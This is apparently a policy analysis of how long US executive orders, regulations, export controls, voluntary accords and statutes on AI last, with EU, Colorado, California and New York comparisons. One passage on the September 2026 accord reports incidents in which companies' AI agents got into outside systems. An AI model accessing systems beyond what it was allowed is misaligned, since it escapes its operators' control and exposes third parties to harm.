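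Under Obama, a 2009 Justice Department memo told federal prosecutors not to make medical cannabis a priority. After Colorado and Washington State voted in 2012 to legalise recreational use, another memo told prosecutors mostly to leave the matter to the states, though many people had expected federal officials to shut the new markets down. An industry grew up, creating jobs and hundreds of millions of dollars in tax revenue, and spending on lobbying for legalisation rose sharply. By 2016 Microsoft was offering state governments software to track cannabis sales.

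Trump's first Attorney General, Jeff Sessions, opposed legalisation and rescinded the memos in January 2018. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado who had not supported legalisation in 2012, responded by blocking Justice Department nominees. He held up 20 over three months, until he received a promise that the department would leave Colorado's industry alone. Two years after Sessions acted, there was no sign that federal enforcement had resumed. As with the surplus weapons, the policy's effects continued after the government cancelled it, but this time the obstacle was political, and federal agents could still have raided the shops.

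Policy feedback can also work through the courts. In 2012 the Obama administration began protecting from deportation some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children, under a programme called Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals. When the Trump administration tried to end it, the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that officials had not properly considered how far people had come to rely on it. By then its beneficiaries had started degrees, businesses and families. The court said officials could decide that other interests mattered more, but only after weighing that reliance. The programme's protection in court depended partly on its legal form, since an agency was ending it and judges can review what agencies do.

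Foster says that statutes may also be harder to reverse for legal reasons, but that those reasons can't explain why some orders survive. His model shows that the selection effect could produce the familiar pattern, but not how much of the pattern it does produce. To measure that, researchers would need to compare orders and statutes won by groups of similar strength.

Recent events fit both the legal explanation and Foster's, so they don't settle the question. Trump had revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders (about 64 percent) by January 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026), but two of Biden's biggest statutes, on infrastructure and semiconductor manufacturing, remained intact. Trump couldn't repeal the statutes alone, which fits the legal explanation. The semiconductor law also set aside $52.7 billion for an industry with strong reason to defend it, which fits Foster's.

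Both explanations matter to a group choosing a vehicle for an AI rule. A group too weak to pass a statute may have no option but an order, and whether that order survives will depend heavily on whether the group wins new allies before the presidency changes hands. A group that narrowly passes a statute in an unusually favourable year still gets the legal protection, but may lack the political strength that normally comes with it.

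### Why the averages understate the risk to an AI safety order

An adviser who read only the historical averages could be badly misled about AI. Adding the full 4.5 points for an opposing successor to the 11 percent average still gives a reassuring figure of less than 16 percent. In a Hoover Institution conversation with Thrower, the interviewer cited another reassuring figure from her research, that orders last up to thirteen years on average before a president fully revokes them.

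These averages include thousands of orders that no politician has a reason to attack, such as those adjusting pay scales or exempting one official from compulsory retirement. They also include many handovers between presidents of the same party. An order that imposes contested duties on a powerful industry has little in common with most of the sample. Thrower found that presidents are more likely to revoke an order when doing so would move policy a long way, as it usually would with a contested order.

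Past revocations have also become a poorer guide to future ones. In their first years, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama revoked 9 of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. In the first year of his second term, Trump revoked 104, about four times Bush's total. For an order that the other party openly opposes, 64 percent is probably a better starting estimate of the chance of revocation than 16 percent, though it is based on one president's treatment of one predecessor and may be exceptional.

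The content of AI orders makes them even less likely to last. Until the early 1950s, most executive orders directly moved or assigned government property or staff. Since Reagan's presidency, only about one in five has done so, and most of the rest start a policy process or change how agencies are managed. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents have little property to work with in some fields, and technology seems to be one of them. Of the 104 technology orders in their data, which span more than eighty years, only about ten (9.6 percent) had irreversible outcomes. No one has published a separate figure for AI, but Biden's 2023 order consisted mostly of reversible measures such as deadlines, guidelines and assessments.

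Policy feedback is also likely to favour the opponents of an AI safety order. The cannabis memos held back enforcement, so businesses made money and then defended the policy. A safety order would instead impose costs on a few firms, giving them a reason to oppose it. In Foster's terms, its supporters start weak and the policy may do little to strengthen them. It could still gain some allies, such as firms that sell testing and auditing, or developers who have already paid to comply and want their competitors to do the same. AI companies' support for the government's testing institute was a modest example, though the institute imposed no duties on them.

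Orders that loosen AI rules are more likely to last because the firms that benefit can use their profits to resist new restrictions. But they can still be revoked. In *Executive (Dis)Order*, the advocacy group States United counted 292 executive orders that Trump signed between January 2025 and 22 October 2026, all while his party controlled both chambers of Congress. Studies by Thrower and by Lowande and Poznansky suggest that such orders are more likely to be revoked when the other party takes over.

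### Which AI orders would be hardest to undo

An order to release information should be the hardest kind to undo. If a president has the government publish test results, records of AI accidents or the software used to test models, a successor can stop further releases but cannot recall what people have already copied. In 1982, for example, Reagan removed the automatic deadlines for declassifying records, and the number of pages declassified fell from about 33 million a year under President Jimmy Carter to about 10 million. But releases never stopped, and everything already released remained public. For AI, however, test results for one model lose much of their value when the next one appears.

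Buying equipment can also help an executive order last. Once an agency has bought computers and built a secure laboratory for testing models, the next president can put them to another use but can't get back the full price. Officials also have some reason to keep the programme going because idle equipment is embarrassing. However, AI chips age quickly, so the advantage may last only a few years without new money. The president who signs the order also needs Congress to provide the funds, and an opposing Congress is less likely to agree.

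Hiring staff offers weaker protection, because people can resign and a new administration can leave their posts empty. Lowande and Poznansky count an order as irreversible if it gives personnel a new purpose, but not if it tells existing officials to meet as a task force. A permanent office can do more than its formal powers suggest. The Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors government secrecy, has never been able to force agencies to comply. But by the time Reagan changed the rules, regular reports on declassification had been coming out for about a decade, so historians and journalists noticed at once and protested. An AI testing office that published its findings every year could build a similar audience. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by autumn 2026, so it had less of this protection.

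Recurring duties, such as the annual risk assessments in Biden's order, are the easiest to undo, because a hostile successor can end all their future benefits with a single signature. Safety policy depends heavily on these duties, since models keep changing and last year's report is of little use in judging this year's risks. An order can still leave a permanent public record if it requires officials to publish each report as it arrives.

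When an order's effects cannot be undone, the president who acts first has the advantage, and that president may not be the one who favours caution. If an order allows the sale of advanced AI chips to another country, a successor can ban further sales but cannot retrieve the chips already delivered. If the government publishes the weights of a model it owns, no later order can make them secret again.

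## Binding companies without a new law

An executive order instructs agencies, so a president who wants to bind AI developers without a new law has to use a power in an existing statute or persuade the companies to agree. Between 2023 and 2026, Biden and Trump tried regulations, export controls and voluntary agreements.

| Route and case | Force on companies | Time to make | Who can end it, and how fast |
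|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation: the 2024 reporting rule for AI developers | Binding once final, which this one never was | More than ten months from Biden's order to a proposal; unfinished four months later | The agency, through a new rulemaking that often takes a year or more; Congress and the president together, in the months after the rule is issued |
| Export regulation: the January 2025 chip rule | Binding, with criminal penalties | In force on the day of issue; most duties due four months later | The Commerce Department alone, in a day |
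| Export control on one developer: Anthropic, June 2026 | Binding, with criminal penalties | No public comment needed | The Commerce Department alone; it lasted 19 days |
| Framework for access before release: the June 2026 order | None in law | About two months | The president, or any company for its own part, at once |
| White House accord of September 2026 | None in law | One signing ceremony; dates followed nine weeks later | Any signatory for its own part, at once |

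### How an agency makes a regulation

An agency normally first publishes a draft rule in the Federal Register, with its reasons and the statute it relies on. Anyone can comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency then has to answer the important comments and publish a final version, which takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days later if the rule has large economic effects. White House staff review the draft and final versions of significant rules before each is published.

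A president can start this process by executive order but cannot skip it. For example, as Bullock describes it, Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws only told the Federal Communications Commission to start a process for deciding whether to adopt a national transparency standard for AI.

The reporting rule for frontier models, which Biden's 2023 order called for, shows how easily an agency can run out of time. The Commerce Department published its proposal on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. That left just over three months to answer the comments and finish the rule before a new president took office.

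### How a new administration removes one

A regulation already in effect has the best protection, because judges can review an agency's reasons for repealing it. For example, in 1977 the Transportation Department required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Reagan's officials rescinded the requirement in 1981, before any manufacturer had to comply, on the grounds that companies would fit detachable belts and drivers would leave them unfastened. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the department had failed to explain why it had not simply required airbags. The department had to reconsider, and in 1984 it issued a new version of the requirement.

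That protection has limits. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that an agency changing its policy needn't prove the new policy better than the old one, as long as the new policy is lawful and the agency gives good reasons for it. A determined administration can usually meet that standard on a second attempt, and it can stop enforcing the rule in the meantime. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to repeal regulations they considered unlawful and to skip public comment under the law's "good cause" exception.

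A regulation still unfinished on inauguration day has much less protection. New presidents since Reagan have usually begun with a regulatory freeze like the one of January 2025. Trump's memo stopped unfinished rules and told agencies to consider a 60-day delay for published rules that had not yet taken effect. A freeze has little effect on rules already in force. When the Environmental Protection Agency suspended a rule on methane leaks in 2017, a federal appeals court treated the suspension as a change to the rule, which the agency could not make by simple announcement.

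Congress can also cancel a recent regulation under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Both chambers must pass a resolution and the president must sign it, but senators cannot filibuster it, so a simple majority is enough. Presidents rarely agree to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the Act matters mostly right after the presidency changes party, when the new Congress can vote on rules that agencies issued in roughly the last 60 working days of the old one. Congress had used the Act to cancel only one regulation before 2017, but it cancelled sixteen in 2017 and 2018.

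In 2025 this window reached back to about August 2024. Commerce only proposed the reporting rule in September, so the Republican-controlled Congress could have voted to cancel even a final version issued before the handover. The Act would then have barred the agency from reissuing the rule in "substantially the same" form unless a new law authorised it. Supporters of compulsory reporting could therefore have been worse off with a rule finished in December 2024 than with the unfinished one, which a later administration can still propose again.

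An agency that wants an AI regulation to survive a change of party should therefore publish the final version by about the spring of an election year. Biden signed his order in October 2023, so meeting that deadline would have left six or seven months for the whole process.

### The chip rule that Commerce dropped in a day

Export controls work much faster, because Congress has exempted them from most of these steps. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can require a licence for sending sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. It doesn't have to take public comments first, and companies cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge its decisions in court, though they can still bring constitutional claims. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

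On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, Commerce used this power to issue a rule on worldwide exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies faced few restrictions, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, faced an almost complete ban. Most other countries faced limits on how many chips they could buy. AI developers would also have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless the weights were already public.

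Most of the rule's duties were due to begin on 15 May, but on 13 May the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told enforcement staff to ignore it. Commerce said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It promised to publish a formal notice later, but companies could stop preparing that day.

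The exemption that let Biden's officials issue the rule in their last week in office also let Trump's officials drop it without a new rulemaking. If Commerce had needed to take public comments and give reasons that would hold up in court, the repeal would probably have taken a year, and companies would have had to start complying. An agency that chooses the faster statute gives up most of a regulation's protection against the next administration.

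Political support can make up for some of this weakness. Commerce's earlier controls on selling chips to China, from 2022 and 2023, rested on the same statute and outlasted the change of president, although Trump later loosened them for some chips. Both parties broadly wanted to restrict China. The 2025 rule faced powerful opposition from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and from friendly governments placed in its middle group.

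### Export controls on a single developer

The American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. By June it was also offering Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute. On 12 June the Trump administration's Commerce Department applied export controls to both Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July.

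The Brennan Center describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. An export control can have this effect inside the United States because the regulations count giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if nothing crosses a border. A company that serves millions of people online can't readily check each user's nationality, which is probably why Americans lost access to the models too.

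No regulation issued through the ordinary process could have stopped the use of a model so fast. If a model were about to help criminals break into hospitals or power grids, speed would matter more than almost anything else. But Commerce had published no standard that Anthropic could have met in advance. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary by the newsletter Transformer, accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls this method "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Its writer suspected that the real motive was the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models. The public record doesn't settle that question, and outsiders had no good way to check because Commerce did not have to defend its reasons before acting.

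Export controls also have a technical limit. Commerce can make a company switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but not one whose weights are already public.

### The June 2026 order on access before release

Ten days before Commerce acted against Anthropic, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which relied on companies' consent. It fills three pages of the Federal Register, compared with 36 for Biden's order. Trump had nearly signed a stricter draft but pulled it on 21 May after reportedly worrying that it would slow American companies in their competition with China, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). That draft would reportedly have asked developers to give the government access to their models for up to 90 days before release. The signed order reduced this to 30 days.

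Under the order, security agencies would design secret tests of how well models could carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency would use them to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. A clause stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

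Officials can revise the tests as models improve, so this design avoids fixing a compute threshold that would soon be out of date. But the annotated edition *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that the order covers only cyber risks, not biological ones, and only models that a company plans to release. A developer can use a more dangerous model internally without telling anyone. The order also has no procedure for settling disagreements between a company and the government about whether a model is covered.

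The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a major developer could decline to take part, that 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and that the order relies on existing budgets. So the scheme could end in several of the ways described earlier, such as losing its funding, even if no president revokes it.

The agencies reportedly finished the unpublished framework within days of their 1 August deadline. A 9 September letter from a group of advocates, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump to publish it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since published tests could help people find dangerous models and let developers train their models to pass. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, from Tech Policy Press, proposes that officials keep the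 detailed tests classified but publish a simple measure of computation or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review.

Secrecy also makes the framework easier to abandon. If officials quietly stopped asking for access, or accepted one week instead of 30 days, outsiders would have no text to check their conduct against.

### The September accord and its deadlines

By September the companies had disclosed many incidents in which their AI agents got into outside systems. The administration, which officially calls AI "Super Intelligence", responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed it at the White House on 29 September, the day opponents blocked an AI bill in the Senate.

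Trump called the one-page text "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

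The accord had no dates. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was responsible for adding them, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), a news agency report in the Deccan Chronicle, lists preventing overregulation among the force's original aims, along with reporting on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. When the force started work in mid-October, it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

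On 3 December the task force met the six companies and the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out the commitments:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

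The wording gives the companies considerable discretion. They have to hire auditors by a certain date, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This requirement directly addresses the year's incidents, but the minimum standards are internal, so each company can apparently write its own.

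Deadlines still make the accord stronger than it was in September. A journalist can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor, and an embarrassed company may comply even though no court can force it to. Once hired, the auditors will also have a commercial interest in keeping the arrangement going. But a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, and the public will learn only what the companies or the White House choose to release about the audits.

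### Is the voluntary system a licence in practice?

The administration defends voluntary terms mainly by pointing to competition. In the opening section of the June order, Trump attributes American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He acknowledges that advanced models create new security problems, and proposes to solve them by working closely with companies so that the best technology reaches the country's defenders quickly. On this view, a compulsory review would delay American models, including those that find and repair security holes, while Chinese developers kept working.

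The strongest argument for this approach is its speed. Agencies completed the framework about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, whereas Commerce needed more than ten months just to propose the 2024 reporting rule. Companies also have practical reasons to cooperate, such as technical help from the security agencies. But speed doesn't help if a company refuses. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS accepts that the arrangement "can certainly work" but asks for how long, because it makes national security depend on the goodwill of a few firms.

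Adam Conner, of the liberal Center for American Progress, disputes that the system is voluntary. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. He lists questions that outsiders cannot answer because the framework is unpublished, such as which models it covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments. He had made the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress.

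Conner's case depends on the sequence of events. On 12 June Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names were shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

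Observers with different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the June order an involuntary approval system labeled as voluntary. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, reported that OpenAI itself said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

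Conner's claim that the export controls contradict the June order is weaker. The licensing clause states only that the order's own section on frontier models doesn't authorise a compulsory licence. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including Commerce's power over exports. So the administration probably broke the spirit of its promise without violating its wording.

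Conner's account of how the system works in practice is the more convincing one. OpenAI changed a planned launch two weeks after watching a competitor lose its best products, and it waited for permission before going further. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk after the company declined to offer its models for "all lawful purposes". Other developers could see what might happen to them if they fell out with the government. However, Conner's evidence comes from two companies in less than a month. If a developer released a covered model without giving early access and faced no retaliation, that would count against his view, though outsiders might not recognise such a case while the framework stays secret.

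Informal requests are also hard to challenge in court, because there is no permit for a judge to strike down and a company that sues risks further trouble with the government. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and judicial accountability.

An arrangement of this kind has an unusual weakness as a lasting rule, which is that companies comply because they believe the president might act against them. A successor could end most of its practical force by saying that export controls would be used only for exports, even with the June order still in place. A harsher successor could demand 90 days of access, or concessions unrelated to safety, without changing the order's text. Conner wants Congress to replace the whole arrangement with a temporary power to restrict dangerous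 models, subject to public disclosure and court review.

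## Statutes and how they are repealed, delayed or left unenforced

A temporary power like the one Conner proposes would need a statute, and once Congress had passed it, no later president could cancel it alone. But a law can lose its effect even while its text survives. Since 2024, European legislators have postponed a large part of their AI Act, Colorado legislators have replaced an AI law before it took effect, and Trump has spent a year declining to enforce a law on TikTok that the Supreme Court had just upheld. None of these cases involved a new majority repealing its opponents' work, which is what drafters usually worry about most.

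### The votes a repeal needs

Repealing a federal statute takes a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. The Constitution requires only a simple majority in the Senate, but Senate rules let a minority prolong debate (a filibuster) until 60 senators vote to end it. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes.

The morning after the November 2026 midterm elections, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) estimated that the Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, by some measures their best result since Watergate. On that provisional count, they would still be four senators short of ending a filibuster, and 11 senators and 29 representatives short of overriding a veto. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a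 commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that AI bills will have to survive a veto from an administration that favours light regulation. The same vote thresholds would protect an AI statute, once passed, from repeal after a Republican landslide of equal size.

Congressional majorities rarely achieve even their top priorities without support from the minority party. Maryland Today's *Majority Party Rules* describes research that identified 254 priorities set by majorities over 30 years. The majorities achieved only 10 of them, or 4 percent, without minority party support.

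Repeals do worse than other bills. The political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead studied bills introduced in Congress over 60 years and sorted them into new laws, amendments, renewals, spending bills and repeals. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber, and they were also less likely to become law after the researchers accounted for other features of each bill. Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, gives three reasons for this:

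- The sponsors of a new law can add something for each member whose vote they need. A repeal offers only a choice between the law and whatever came before it, so there is less to trade.
- A law creates groups that benefit from it and will fight to keep it.
- The party that passed the law treats it as part of its reputation and resists repeal, even if the law is defective.

The second reason applies better to pensions and similar benefits, which Ragusa has in mind, than to an AI safety law, which imposes costs on a few firms while many people each benefit a little. The other two reasons apply to an AI law as much as to any other law.

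The Senate can avoid the 60-vote requirement through reconciliation, a procedure for passing certain budget bills by simple majority, provided each item is mainly about taxes or spending. In 2017 Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, but later that year they used a tax bill to cut its penalty for being uninsured to zero. A duty to report AI accidents would be hard to remove this way because it barely affects the budget. Money for a testing institute, or a tax credit for companies that accept audits, would be much easier to cut this way.

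The filibuster is only a Senate practice. Simple majorities ended it for most appointments in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominees in 2017, and a future majority could do the same for legislation. An AI statute's protection from repeal therefore depends partly on whether later senators keep the filibuster even when it obstructs them.

### What happened to laws after they passed

Several research groups have applied survival analysis, or similar methods, to laws and the bodies that laws create. They measured different things, so comparing their results requires some care.

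*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) studied how long significant laws kept their original terms before Congress amended them. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. *The Lifecycle of Public Policy* (Ragusa, 2010) examined the repeal of landmark laws passed since 1951. Ragusa and Birkhead later collected major repeals over a much longer period, as LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* explains. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) looked at government agencies.

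| Study | What the researchers followed | Event they counted | When the event was more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltzman and Shipan | Significant laws | Amendment, whether it strengthened or weakened the law | A diverse coalition had passed the law |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | Domestic programmes created 1971–2003 | End of the programme | The party balance in Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created it |
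| Ragusa and Birkhead, in LegBranch | Major laws, with repeals from 1877 to 2012 | Repeal | Voters had removed the coalition that passed the law, and the new majority was united |
| *Political Learning from Rare Events* | Federal agencies created 1946–1997 | End of the agency | About five years after creation, and when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress |

These findings have mixed implications for a law passed by a narrow majority. Maltzman and Shipan found that strong, unified coalitions were better at protecting their laws from later change. A law passed by a narrow majority isn't necessarily weak by this measure, because the majority can be unified, and 51 senators who agree may write a clearer law than 70 who each insisted on an exception.

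Berry, Burden and Howell's result implies a greater risk for such a law, because losing a few seats at the next election can turn a narrow majority into a minority. However, their evidence comes from spending programmes, which Congress can cut in every annual budget. A duty on companies doesn't need new money each year, although the office that enforces it does.

Ragusa and Birkhead's work suggests that laws are most at risk of repeal when a united opposing party regains its majority after a long time in the minority, because it has a backlog of laws it wants to undo. The Republicans were in this position after 1994, when they won both chambers together for the first time in four decades. Over the next six years Congress repealed the national speed limit, the main cash welfare programme and a Depression-era law separating commercial from investment banking. One party's control of both the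 presidency and Congress was only a weak predictor of repeal by comparison. Control of Congress has changed hands often since 2006, so neither party has had long to build up a backlog.

Ragusa and Birkhead found that a law was most likely to be repealed within ten years of its passage, after which the chance dropped dramatically. If Congress passed an AI statute in 2027, those ten years would include the presidential elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036. A new AI agency created that year would be most at risk of being abolished around 2032, if it followed the average in *Political Learning from Rare Events*.

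The Congress elected in 2024 tested some of these ideas. Ragusa expected two of Biden's laws, the semiconductor law and the Inflation Reduction Act, to have a good chance of surviving, although most Republicans had voted against both. Both subsidised companies in Republican districts, and 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal the clean energy tax credits "prematurely". He was right about the semiconductor law, which had passed the Senate by 64 votes to 33 with 17 Republicans in favour. But in July 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to end or shorten many of the clean energy credits in the Inflation Reduction Act. The Senate vote was 51 to 50, the same margin by which Democrats had passed that law in 2022, also through reconciliation. Two laws are limited evidence, but they suggest that if a party can pass a law without its opponents' votes, those opponents will probably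 be able to cut it back in the same way.

A federal AI safety law would probably not have this problem, because its sponsors couldn't pass it through reconciliation. Unless the Senate abandons the filibuster, a law that imposes duties on developers needs 60 votes there, so it will need support from both parties. In 2027 a Democratic Congress would also need a Republican president to sign it. Partisan repeal would then be unlikely, since both parties would share responsibility for the law. Maltzman and Shipan's findings suggest that it would be more likely than most laws to be amended, but that may not be bad. Their data count a law as changed even if Congress strengthened it, so an AI statute that Congress updated every few years would look short-lived in such a study even if it worked well.

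### How Europe postponed its rules

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were due to start later. Some of the heaviest fall on makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people who ask for a loan. These makers have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, which the Act lists by their use rather than as safety parts of products like lifts and medical devices.

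In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late and many countries had not yet chosen enforcement authorities. The European Parliament and the national governments agreed to a delay, and the duties for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

The change needed a proposal from the Commission and the consent of both the Parliament and a large majority of governments. The Act was therefore protected by several veto players, but veto players protect a rule only if at least one of them wants to keep it as it is. Once the standards were late, all of them had a reason to prefer a later date.

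A duty that hasn't started is also easier to attack than one already in force. Policy feedback, in which a law creates supporters who then defend it, can hardly have begun, since no rejected job applicant has yet used the rules to challenge a decision and few auditors earn a living from them. Companies that prepared early lose some of their advantage when the duty is delayed, but they are unlikely to campaign for their own regulation.

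The delay will have some permanent effects. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Moving the date therefore gives companies another sixteen months to sell systems that may never have to comply. Systems intended for use by public authorities must still comply eventually.

The delay did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to the concerns behind Biden's 2023 order. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks, take steps to reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American order's threshold.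 The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. These duties bind American companies that offer their models in Europe, and no single official can cancel them. The Act has clearly achieved more on general-purpose models than Biden's order, whose permanent reporting rule never took effect, but on high-risk systems it has so far achieved much less than its sponsors promised.

### How Colorado replaced its law before it started

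Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed one of the first broad American AI laws in May 2024. It covered AI systems that affect important decisions about people, such as those on jobs and loans, and was mainly meant to prevent discrimination. Polis had doubts when he signed it and asked legislators to revisit the law before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

Colorado's legislators couldn't agree on how to change the state's AI law in their regular 2025 session. In a special session later that year, they agreed only on a new starting date, 30 June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). A working group that included legislators and staff of the governor and attorney general then negotiated a replacement. Governor Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the original law was due to start. The original law will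 now never take effect, and the new one starts on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The legislators removed the old law's central requirements, which were a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and a yearly assessment of each system's effects. Companies must still keep records and tell people when AI plays a part in an important decision, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Jordan and Moore's test is whether the goals changed as well as the instrument. By that test, Colorado came closer to ending the old law than amending it, because legislators replaced a duty to prevent harm with a duty to disclose.

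The survival studies would not have predicted this outcome, because they point to a change of party as the main danger to a law. Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers when Colorado passed the law, delayed it and replaced it. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported broad support from both parties for the replacement. A law can lose the backing of the people who made it, especially if they passed it with doubts and left themselves nearly two years to reconsider.

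Federal pressure may have contributed to the deal. According to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws named Colorado's, the developer xAI sued the state over its law, and the federal government joined the suit. But Polis had asked for changes a year and a half before the order, and legislators had already failed twice to agree on them. The lawsuit probably made a deal more urgent without being its main cause.

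Colorado's original statute never bound any company, so in its first two years it achieved less than Biden's executive order, which produced some compulsory reports within three months of his signing it. The replacement statute should do more than an executive order from January, because it can fine private companies that fail to disclose their use of AI, which a governor's order normally could not do. Its effect still depends on the attorney general, who has until 1 January 2027 to write rules on important terms in the law.

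### Pre-emption and the state laws on frontier AI

Congress can override a state statute even when the statute would be hard to repeal within the state. Many AI laws could be overridden this way. The number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 by 2024, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026).

In 2025 Republicans tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. They put the ban in Trump's main budget bill, which was going through reconciliation and so needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The House passed the bill. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected to the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. House leaders tried to add similar language to the annual defence bill that November, as *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes, but that attempt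 also failed.

Trump then signed his order on 11 December 2025. He could not displace state laws himself, so he told agencies to challenge them in court, withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous, and draft a pre-emption bill for Congress. Only the bill could settle the matter nationally, and according to Gaikwad and colleagues, Congress had still not enacted pre-emption as of November 2026.

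California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report such dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

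New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act later in the same month that Trump issued his order, which suggests that the order did little to deter her. Legislators then brought the act closer to California's law, and its requirements are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

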